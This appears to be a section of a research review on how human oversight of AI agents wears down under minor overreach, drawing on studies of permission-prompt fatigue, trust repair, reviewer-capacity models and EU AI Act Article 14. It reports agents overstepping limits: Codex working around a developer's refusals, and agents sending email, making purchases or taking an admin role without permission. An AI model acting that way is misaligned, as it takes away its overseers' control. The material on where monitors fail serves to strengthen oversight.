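People may also stop supervising an agent because they can see what it is doing but can't prevent it. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. Fourteen people each completed six tasks using three versions of a tool. The full version highlighted private information on the page and let the user decide whether the agent could have it. Another version only highlighted the information, and the third did neither.

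Participants found the version that notified them without giving them control more frustrating than the full version. In interviews, some also described anxiety and helplessness. One complained about being told of a privacy-related action they couldn't stop, and said "it's almost better not to tell me anything at all". The researchers conclude that telling people about actions they can't control is worse than not telling them.

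The ratings do not support that stronger claim. Frustration differed significantly only between the full version and notice without control, and not between notice without control and no notice at all. Participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly among the three versions (p = 0.06), although a study with 14 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

The study also describes resignation, in which people stop protecting their data because they assume it is already compromised. Its example is the same participant who complained about notice without control. This person did not much care what the agent saw because the information had probably leaked long ago, so the resignation came from earlier experience with other services. Much of the evidence on both feelings comes from this one interview.

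The researchers did not test whether helplessness changed how people supervised, such as whether participants who had watched an agent take information without permission later checked less or missed more. In the full version, users could click to hide private information that the tool had overlooked, but they seldom did, which suggests that having control may not be enough. The researchers attribute this to the effort of constant monitoring and to an assumption that the agent might need the information. One participant said that if the agent needed constant supervision, "I might as well do it myself". That person would respond to the burden by switching the agent off rather than letting it act unchecked.

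Helplessness should be strongest when people try to stop an agent and fail. The nearest case comes from a developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed. The developer was using OpenAI's Codex to fix a bug, in a mode where it was supposed to ask first. The developer refused several times, but this seemed to have little effect. Codex carried on by another route, and the developer felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do".

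The same developer had reason to think that refusing an agent's requests was useless, but reported still reading them and approving each one by hand, and called the work exhausting. "Horror stories" about agents had made the developer more cautious, and when an agent asked to delete something, the developer preferred to do it personally. It is unclear from the interview whether these habits began before or after the refusals.

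## What decides whether people watch more, tire or give up

People in the seven cases watched more closely, became exhausted or gave up, and sometimes more than one of these happened in the same case. The table compares what the machine did, what the people supervising it could do about it, and how they responded.

| Case | What went wrong | How often | Could people see it? | Did correcting it work? | Easy way out? | Measure | Effect |
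|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator, Parasuraman and colleagues | Missed gauge faults | 2 or 7 of 16 faults every ten minutes | Only by checking the gauge | Yes | No | Faults caught | Poor watching if reliability was steady, close watching if it varied |
| Alarms, Manzey and colleagues, Ancker and colleagues | False or unneeded alerts | Up to 90% of alarms in the laboratory | The alert, yes; whether it mattered, only by checking | Dismissed reminders often came back | Ignoring them | Responses to alerts | Fewer responses, especially without a check or under extra work |
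| Driver assistance, Cox and colleagues, Nordhoff and De Winter | Unwanted warnings, steering and braking | Unknown per car | Yes, at once | Yes, for the moment | Usually a button or menu | Settings, interviews | Some switched it off, others watched more closely |
| Permission prompts, Anthropic | A dangerous command among ordinary prompts | Once per tester | Yes, by reading the prompt | Yes | Yes, in everyday use | Commands blocked, settings | Catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%; many users bypassed prompts |
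| Everyday assistant, Yan | Extra purchases, posts, deletions and private reading | 7 of 18 actions | Usually, before it happened | Yes | "Allow" rules, for one group | Oversteps blocked | 40% to 60% blocked, no clear trend |
| Faulty code, Dissanayake and colleagues | Visible and silent coding faults | One of each in three tasks | Silent faults only by the right test or close reading | Yes | No | Silent faults fixed | Perhaps more care for one task |
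| Developers at work, Wu and colleagues | Unrequested changes, among other faults | Unknown | Often only in a diff or log | Sometimes | Auto-approval, or working without the agent | Self-reported habits | Closer control, strain and careless approval together |

Comparing rows of the table proves little because the cases differ in so many ways. Many owners switched off their lane systems, for example, but the flight simulator's computer had no off switch. Studies that changed one condition and held the rest steady are more informative. Such studies exist for competing tasks, the effort a check takes, and feedback. The evidence for the other conditions is thinner.

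### Other work, the cost of a check and feedback

Having other work to do is the best-supported cause of people watching poorly. It made people worse at watching a steadily reliable computer in the flight simulator, and less likely to check alarms in the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

But having other tasks does not by itself determine how closely people watch. The simulator group whose computer varied in reliability had the same extra tasks and still watched closely. In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, the number of patients had no detectable effect on how many reminders a doctor accepted. Yan's participants had nothing else to do and still let through at least 40% of the oversteps.

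A quick check helps if it shows whether something is wrong. The chemical-plant students kept checking even when most alarms were false, because a quick look was always enough to tell whether an alarm was real. Yan's rule-writers also spent only about nine seconds on each prompt, yet they approved two-thirds of the oversteps they saw. The prompt showed the action the assistant proposed, but they still had to work out whether the task called for it. For developers, a full check often takes a lot of time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produce.

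People also watch better when they learn what they missed. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people much less likely to follow a consistently wrong AI. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues also did better after seeing their results, but the study had no comparison group.

In both studies, however, a miss was a real failure. A user who is told they missed ten harmless oversteps learns that missing them has few consequences. Feedback could therefore make the user less careful, but none of the cases tests this.

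### Seeing the overstep and remembering it

An overstep can make people watch an agent more closely only if they notice it. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that an AI citing an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". Another did not look at much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". The second person would not suspect an agent that did the job and also changed an extra file.

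Whether a serious action looks different from a trivial one may matter more than whether it is visible. Visibility is clearly not enough, since people learn to ignore alarms, which are made to be noticed, and Anthropic's testers usually approved the dangerous command when it was in front of them. Hospital staff kept responding quickly to alarms marked as severe, but a permission prompt for a destructive command looks much like a prompt to run the tests. Parasuraman and Riley listed saliency, or how much something stands out, among the influences on monitoring, alongside workload and the machine's reliability and consistency.

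Studies differ on how long people stay careful after a failure. The programmers' extra care seemed to fade after one correct task, though that result depends on six people, and the drivers studied by Ebinger and colleagues looked away again as soon as the car worked properly again. But the students studied by Reichenbach and colleagues kept checking for about two hours after one early failure. An agent's noticeable oversteps may be days apart, and no experiment here covers a gap of even one day.

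### An easy way out and corrections that fail

Drivers more often left lane systems on when they had to use a menu rather than a button to switch them off, so ease of switching off probably matters. Claude Code makes it very easy to stop prompts, and most users have stopped at least some. But ease matters little to people who are content with a system, such as the Mazda owners who left their lane systems on whether the control was a button or a menu.

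People who can't opt out of supervising may stop anyway, and this may be harder to notice. The flight simulator had no off switch, and people neglected the gauges. A tester who blocks 5% of dangerous commands protects a computer hardly better than someone who has turned the prompts off, but looks like an active supervisor in the records.

People probably give up sooner if their corrections don't last. That would fit the driver who switched the system off at the third unwanted lane change, the clinicians who kept dismissing repeated reminders, and the developers who did a task themselves when correcting an agent would take more effort.

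But all three had other possible reasons, so none of this isolates the effect of a failed correction. The developer whose agent found a way around several refusals kept reading every request rather than giving up. In the flight simulator, people watched poorly even though corrections always worked. Failed corrections may well make people give up, but this is the least tested of the seven conditions.

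### Clumsiness or disregard

None of the seven cases varied how people explained an overstep to themselves. Someone who finds an edited configuration file may think that the agent misjudged which files belonged to the task, or that it edited the file despite an instruction to leave it alone. Researchers who study trust between people call the first a competence violation (a failure of skill) and the second an integrity violation (a breach of principles that the other person expects to be followed).

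*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why it should matter whether a failure is one of skill or honesty. Skilled people sometimes perform badly, so one poor performance is weak evidence of low skill. But most people believe that honest people don't cheat, so they treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty. Later honest acts do little to offset it, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

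The same reasoning can be sound for agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled agent oversteps through clumsiness in 20% of tasks and an unskilled one in 40%, while a generally obedient agent ignores an instruction in 1% of tasks and a disobedient one in 20%. A user who starts out thinking both kinds equally likely should be 67% sure that the agent is unskilled after one clumsy overstep, but 95% sure that it is disobedient after one ignored instruction. It then takes three tasks without another lapse to bring the first estimate below 50%, and fifteen to do the same for the second.

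To test how trust recovers, Kim and colleagues showed 200 students a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior tax job. A former employer had accused the applicant of understating a client's capital gains, either through ignorance of the tax code or on purpose. The applicant then apologised or denied it. Students rated the applicant's integrity higher, and were more willing to hire the applicant and assign responsibilities, when the applicant apologised for ignorance or denied cheating. Their ratings of the applicant's competence and their willingness to take a risk on the applicant showed no such pattern. In a second experiment, a denial did more harm than an apology if evidence of guilt came out later. An AI agent's log could provide such evidence if it contradicts the agent's account.

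The experiments do not show that an integrity violation initially does more damage than a competence violation. In a pilot study, an accusation of ignorance and an accusation of cheating each sharply lowered every rating, including those for competence and integrity. The students also judged a stranger only once and had no work to supervise.

Experiments with robots partly support this. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot departed from a person's directive and then gave a reason. Blaming outside factors restored the most trust, and blaming its own integrity restored the least. But *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three violations, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's view of a robot's integrity or ability. Repeated overreach may therefore cause a lasting loss of trust even when people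 see it as clumsiness.

People seem to explain an AI's unrequested actions in terms of intent. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI an innocent goal and the AI chose harmful means that lost money. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. In their explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 18% a broken norm and only 6% the AI's capability. However, the loss was serious, and people may not look for intent when an AI does something minor, such as tidying a folder without being asked.

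In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied oversteps closer to everyday ones. They had 20 computer science undergraduates do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Students were often willing to tolerate imperfect output, but they objected when the agent acted without showing them first, even if they rated the result a success. The researchers call this "delegation regret". It was strongest when the agent emailed a professor, a task on which trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 and the wish to be asked first averaged 4.65. Checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction.

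It is debatable whether the email was overreach, because the task was to draft and send it, but the students had no chance to read it before it was sent. The study also does not show whether they saw the agent's behaviour as disregard or as poor judgement about when to ask.

If users think an agent overstepped out of clumsiness, they will probably check that kind of action more, as people did in the Berlin experiments after seeing one kind of failure. If they think it acted out of disregard, they have reason to suspect everything it does, and will probably either watch all of it or switch the agent off. This is a prediction, and none of these trust studies measured how many bad actions people later caught. Trust is a poor substitute for that count. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust recovered while the extra checking continued. A direct test would show everyone the same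 unrequested edit, vary whether the agent had misread an instruction or overridden it, and count the bad actions people caught in the next tasks.

### Do people watch more, then tire, then give up?

The three effects could plausibly occur in sequence. The agent's first oversteps would alarm the user, who would start checking everything. The checking would tire the user, who would eventually turn on auto-approval or abandon the agent. Some evidence supports each stage.

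Of the three responses, watching more is the best supported. In the Berlin experiments, one or two real failures made people check more. Those failures were errors rather than oversteps, but one user surveyed by Mittal and colleagues also checked more after out-of-scope changes.

The evidence that closer watching leads to exhaustion is much weaker. Anthropic's testers caught less as their sessions went on, but repeated oversteps had not made them vigilant beforehand. The students who became vigilant in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues showed little sign of tiring. No study here shows that people who check more after a failure tire sooner than people who never increased their checking.

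The evidence that exhaustion leads people to give up is mainly anecdotal. Anthropic, while promoting auto mode, reported that Gusto, a business customer, adopted it because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues stopped caring after many similar requests. These accounts fit the sequence, but in both the fatigue came from prompts, and neither mentions an earlier period when people watched more closely because an agent had overstepped.

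People also reach the last stage by other routes. A driver can switch off a lane warning in the first week without ever watching it closely. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked an AI's work at first, then stopped because the work was good, not because of exhaustion: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some people move in the opposite direction, like the driver who stopped using Autopilot but resumed after about a month. Parasuraman and Riley noted that large differences between individuals make the use of automation hard to predict, so one sequence is unlikely to fit everyone.

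No case follows the same people from watching more to tiring to giving up, and averages can suggest that sequence merely because the group's membership changed. In Anthropic's usage records, full auto-approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. Suppose 100 new users all run the same number of sessions, and 20 always auto-approve while 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 get fed up and leave, auto-approval rises to 40% of sessions although nobody has changed their habits. Wu and colleagues leave for future studies the hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

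### Guarding one action and waving another through

The same person can watch some of an agent's actions more closely, tire of checking others and give up checking still others. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* gave an agent wide freedom to find files but wanted to approve its emails. Most of Yan's participants who approved every action by hand allowed the call to the airport but refused the public post about travelling. In one afternoon, a developer could read every line of changed code, approve internet access by reflex and let the test suite run with prompts turned off.

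This can be a sensible way to use limited attention. Several of the users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked important work and let low-stakes work through. But the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little sign that people make up for leniency in one place with care in another. It compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 development activities with their approval of seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairings, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more without close review. Although 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, the survey did not test whether this made up for the lack of close review.

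A single catch rate can therefore mislead. Suppose a user catches 90% of unwanted deletions and 10% of unwanted network requests. If half of the agent's oversteps are of each kind, the user catches 50% of them overall. If nine in ten oversteps the following month are network requests, the overall catch rate falls to 18%. The user would seem to have tired or given up, even though they supervised the agent in the same way.

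## What this means for oversight that depends on attentive people

Most plans for controlling AI agents depend on a person noticing a bad action in time. A guide to managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to arrange this. A person can approve actions at checkpoints, watch the agent as it works, review finished work in batches, or supervise with the help of an AI check. Each needs a different kind of attention, and minor overreach would wear it down in a different way.

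### What each scheme asks of a person

Requiring a person to approve each action only works if they judge the two-hundredth prompt as carefully as the second. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that. Minor overreach adds prompts and makes requests outside the task seem normal.

Single prompts also hide the combined effect of several actions. Suppose an agent asks to copy a client list into a shared folder, and an hour later asks to invite a contractor to that folder. Each request looks harmless, but together they give the contractor the client list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that per-action approval cannot reveal such combinations, and that a full log reveals them only to reviewers willing to piece the sequence together. Someone used to approving small extras one at a time is unlikely to do that unaided. The paper proposes prompts that describe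 the combined consequence.

To watch and interrupt an agent, a person must be looking at the right moment and act before the agent finishes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's Operator, whose "watch mode" requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. But people in the flight simulator neglected the gauges when they had other work, and most people who use an agent also have other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

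Minor overreach also gives people a good reason not to interrupt. If stopping and redirecting the agent takes two minutes, and tidying up a small overstep takes one, it makes more sense to tidy up afterwards than to interrupt. But the user has to decide whether to interrupt before knowing how far the agent will go. An agent that deletes one temporary file may stop there or go on to delete the rest of the folder.

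Reviewing finished work lets people choose when to concentrate, but they have to work out what the agent did, and it must still be reversible. Some evidence suggests that this kind of attention also declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

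The agents' developers updated them during the study, so approval may have risen because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Reviewers could also have learned which tasks to give an agent. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

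The drop in comments is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because reviewers often use comments to ask for changes, so someone who approves more code will write fewer of them. The study did not count the faults that reviewers missed, so it gives no catch rate. The drop is consistent with people looking less closely after many acceptable results, and harmless extra edits would add to those results. Oversteps outside the code, such as an email the agent sent, would not appear in the pull request.

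When an automated check passes only some actions to the user, prompts are rare, but the user has to give each one full attention and remember that the check also misses things. Minor overreach makes such a check hard to design. If it flags every small overstep, most of its prompts will concern harmless actions, and users will probably come to treat them like false alarms. If it lets small oversteps through, users will see few signs that the agent oversteps at all.

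Such a check can catch overreach that a tired person might approve. Anthropic describes an employee who asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch. But that mismatch was unusually clear, and most minor overreach is more ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because file edits escaped the check.

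### A model in which asking more catches less

If reviewers' attention runs out, a system that asks them about more actions could be less safe than one that asks about fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) presents a simple model of this. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the guard passes the rest to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

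The reviewer starts out perfect and tires after a certain number of reviews. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, so it is 60% after 45 reviews and reaches its floor of 20% after 65.

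A dangerous action can get through because the guard never sent it for review or because the reviewer was too tired to stop it. Sending more actions for review reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Suppose a reviewer has done 45 reviews, with five dangerous actions still to come before their catch rate reaches its floor. One extra review lowers the chance of catching each of those five by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.10 catches. The reviewer has a 0.60 chance of catching the extra action if it is dangerous, so reviewing it is worthwhile only if it has more than about a one-in-six chance of being dangerous.

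In this model, extra prompts do harm when they use up the reviewer's attention on safe actions before the dangerous ones arrive. If every action were equally likely to be dangerous, asking about more of them would always catch more dangerous ones, because even an exhausted reviewer stops one in five.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

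| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking about all 125 actions stops about 36 of the 83 dangerous ones, while asking about only the riskiest 80 stops about 48.

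The best shares in the table should not guide anyone's settings. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. In ordinary work nearly all actions are safe, so the best share would probably be much lower.

No real reviewer took part. Turan chose the shape of the decline, its speed and its floor, and says that the result follows from these assumptions and that a study with people should come next. One person labelled which actions were dangerous. To see how far reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and another called 45 safe.

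The model also leaves out much of how an agent's overreach could affect its supervisor. In the model, the reviewer never recovers with rest, every prompt is equally tiring, and minor overreach matters only by adding prompts. The equation doesn't account for a person who becomes suspicious after catching an unrequested purchase, or who gets annoyed and turns the prompts off.

### The same question with measured catch rates

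In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose an agent produces 200 prompts in a session, and four of them, evenly spread, are dangerous. One falls among the first 50 and three come later. At those rates, the person would catch an average of 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32 of the four, or roughly one every three sessions.

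Suppose a filter reduces the 200 prompts to 40, including three of the four dangerous ones. The person never reaches the fiftieth prompt, so the expected number of catches is 3 × 0.17 = 0.51. If the filter passes only two of the four, the expected number is 0.34, still slightly better than with no filter. If it passes only one, the number falls to 0.17, which is worse than with no filter.

This calculation assumes that the catch rate stays at 17% until the fiftieth prompt and then drops to 5%, the two reported figures. The real decline is probably more gradual, so the last column of the table uses a rate that falls in a straight line from 17% at the start to 5% at the fiftieth prompt, and then stays there.

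| Prompts shown | Dangerous prompts among them | Expected catches, step | Expected catches, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

If attention declines gradually, the filter has to pass on three of the four dangerous prompts to do better than no filter. A filter that removes 80% of the prompts therefore needs to be quite good at keeping the dangerous ones, and any dangerous action it doesn't pass on runs without anyone seeing it.

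Even in the best row, the person stops only about one dangerous action in eight. An automated check that blocked dangerous actions itself, at the 89% rate auto mode achieved on the same test commands, would stop about 3.6 of the four. For blatantly dangerous commands, whether the software can block them matters far more than how many prompts the person sees. An automated check would have less of an advantage on ambiguous oversteps, where the user may be the only one who knows what the request meant.

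### How well the remedies are supported

Some indirect evidence supports sending people fewer prompts. Clinicians who received fewer reminders per visit accepted more of them, and several hospital units that cut useless alarms reported less fatigue. But in Yan's study, people who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts about oversteps and approved a larger share of those they saw. No study has shown that cutting the number of prompts helps agents' users catch more oversteps.

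How the software decides which prompts to drop also matters. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in with its user. In the paper's example, five approvals on a utility file make the agent less likely to ask about that part of the code again, while three refusals on another file make it ask more. This suits developers whose preferences change with the task. In the project's survey of 21 experienced users, 11 wanted check-ins at key milestones.

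A system that infers trust from repeated approvals could mistake exhaustion for trust. Salerno and colleagues warn that such approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If a tired user approves five unrequested edits, the agent may treat this as permission for a sixth. Minor overreach is especially likely to cause this problem because refusing a harmless extra often seems not worth the trouble. Bengio and colleagues suggest relaxing approval requirements based on how well the agent has performed, which is safer if someone measures performance independently of the user's approvals.

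The test of Hedwig can't show whether this happens, because nobody supervised the agent for long enough to tire. Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer, then had it carry out 11 file changes. With the cautious history, it asked about all four changes that a second AI model classified as needing a check, plus two others. Claude Code with equivalent written rules asked about only two of the four. With the permissive history, Hedwig asked four times when the second model classified a check as unnecessary.

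Planted test items are a more direct way to keep people attentive. The software occasionally asks the person to approve a clearly unwanted action, which will not run whatever they choose. It then immediately tells them whether they decided correctly. Experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues suggest that such feedback would help.

Nobody seems to have tried this with people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per tester in its experiment but doesn't report giving the testers feedback. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players decided whether to approve an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they missed about a third of the threats, whereas more than 86% of Anthropic's testers missed the planted command. The players may have done better because they expected threats,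 but they had also chosen to play a game about spotting them, and the two groups saw different commands.

Because the right answer to each planted item is known, an organisation could also use these items to measure its supervisors' catch rate instead of guessing from approval rates. If 50 people each saw one test a week, they would produce about 200 results in a month, enough to estimate an overall catch rate near 17% to within about five percentage points. The tests would have to resemble real oversteps and cover emails, purchases and file changes. Otherwise people might learn to spot the tests, or become careful about only one kind of action.

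Tests could lead people to take real dangers less seriously. If one prompt in 50 is a test and one in 1,000 is a real danger, about 95% of the alarming prompts will be tests. But tests should do less harm than false alarms, because refusing a test is the right response, whereas acting on a false alarm wastes effort. This holds as long as people can't tell tests from real dangers and there are few enough tests not to become a burden.

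Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend rotating reviewers, but neither group tested it. The step calculation suggests that rotation would help within a single session. One person handling all 200 prompts would catch 0.32 of the four dangerous actions on average. Four people handling 50 prompts each would catch 0.68, which is still only 17%. Rotation can't raise the catch rate above a fresh reviewer's, and it may do little about habits that form over months. A replacement also has to learn what the agent's user asked for, and someone supervising a personal assistant has nobody to hand over to.

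Yu and colleagues also suggest giving the work to a second reviewer after a long run of approvals. This could expose a reviewer who has stopped looking, but a careful reviewer of a good agent would also produce a long run of approvals.

Limits that software enforces don't depend on anyone's attention, so they are the most dependable protection against actions that someone can rule out in advance. In Hedwig, for example, a developer can forbid changes to the folder that controls the live product, and the program blocks any the model attempts. Turan notes that this protection covers only the actions the software can detect, and that withholding dangerous access from the agent is stronger than relying on it to ask permission.

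Such limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of the computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. These limits also do little to prevent minor overreach inside the permitted area. An agent allowed to edit a project folder can edit the wrong file in it, and no general rule can forbid that without also forbidding useful work.

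Missing an overstep does less harm when the agent's actions are easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into chunks that a user can reverse together. Salerno and colleagues suggest stating in each permission prompt whether the action is recoverable. A tired user could then save their attention for actions that are not. Undo should help most with small file changes, and hardly at all with a sent email or a leaked password. Users also have to notice an overstep before they can undo it, and they may check less if they know they can reverse mistakes. No study here measured whether being able to undo actions changes how closely people watch.

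Training agents to overstep less reduces the problem at its source and requires no effort from the user. OpenAI's tests of successive models show that large improvements are possible, but that the next version can be worse. No experiment has tested whether people supervise better when they have fewer minor oversteps to deal with.

### Whether a well-behaved agent makes people careless

An agent that almost never oversteps might make its users complacent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose the ability to engage effectively with systems that rarely need intervention. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to intervene when necessary. On this view, small oversteps have some value because they remind people to watch the agent.

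Whether complacency would outweigh the benefit depends on whether training also reduces serious oversteps. Suppose an agent commits one serious overstep per 1,000 tasks and its user catches 40% of them, so an average of 0.6 get through. If better training cuts serious oversteps tenfold, only 0.1 get through even if the user stops watching completely. But if training removes only the minor oversteps and the user's catch rate falls from 40% to 10%, 0.9 would get through, making the agent more dangerous even though it looks safer.

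Zhang and colleagues found harmful and harmless oversteps about equally often in their tests, so the two kinds may have common causes, and training that reduces one may also reduce the other. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tests did not compare agents before and after such training. Developers should therefore measure the two kinds separately, and not treat a drop in user complaints as proof that both have fallen.

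There is also little reason to think that minor oversteps at a steady rate keep people alert. In the flight simulator, people stayed alert when reliability changed, but not when the failure rate was steady. Planted tests can safely supply the missing errors, and they can vary in timing and kind without anyone having to put up with a worse agent. Supervisors can also be told which planted errors they overlooked, which isn't possible when an agent's oversteps go unnoticed.

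Planted tests do less to maintain skill. Someone who no longer understands the code will struggle to judge a subtle change, however alert they are. To address this, Mitchell and colleagues recommend exercises that maintain the overseer's knowledge of the work, along with deliberate pauses that make people think before approving. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation.

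### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control. The requirement would usually cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not a personal email assistant or an ordinary coding agent.

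The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. They can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

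- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two reviewers each caught 17% of errors independently, together they would catch about 31%, or fewer if they shared blind spots.

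Article 14 requires conditions that make attention possible, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require anyone to measure that share. A stop button helps only if the overseer has noticed the problem. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is also unlikely to achieve much alone, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent it. A provider could go further by supplying planted errors as tests and reporting how many of them overseers catch. This would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

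These duties do not apply yet. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, signed on 8 July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

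Companies also have little official guidance on how to show that their oversight works. A company that follows a harmonised standard, an official technical standard for meeting the AI Act, is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers quality management.
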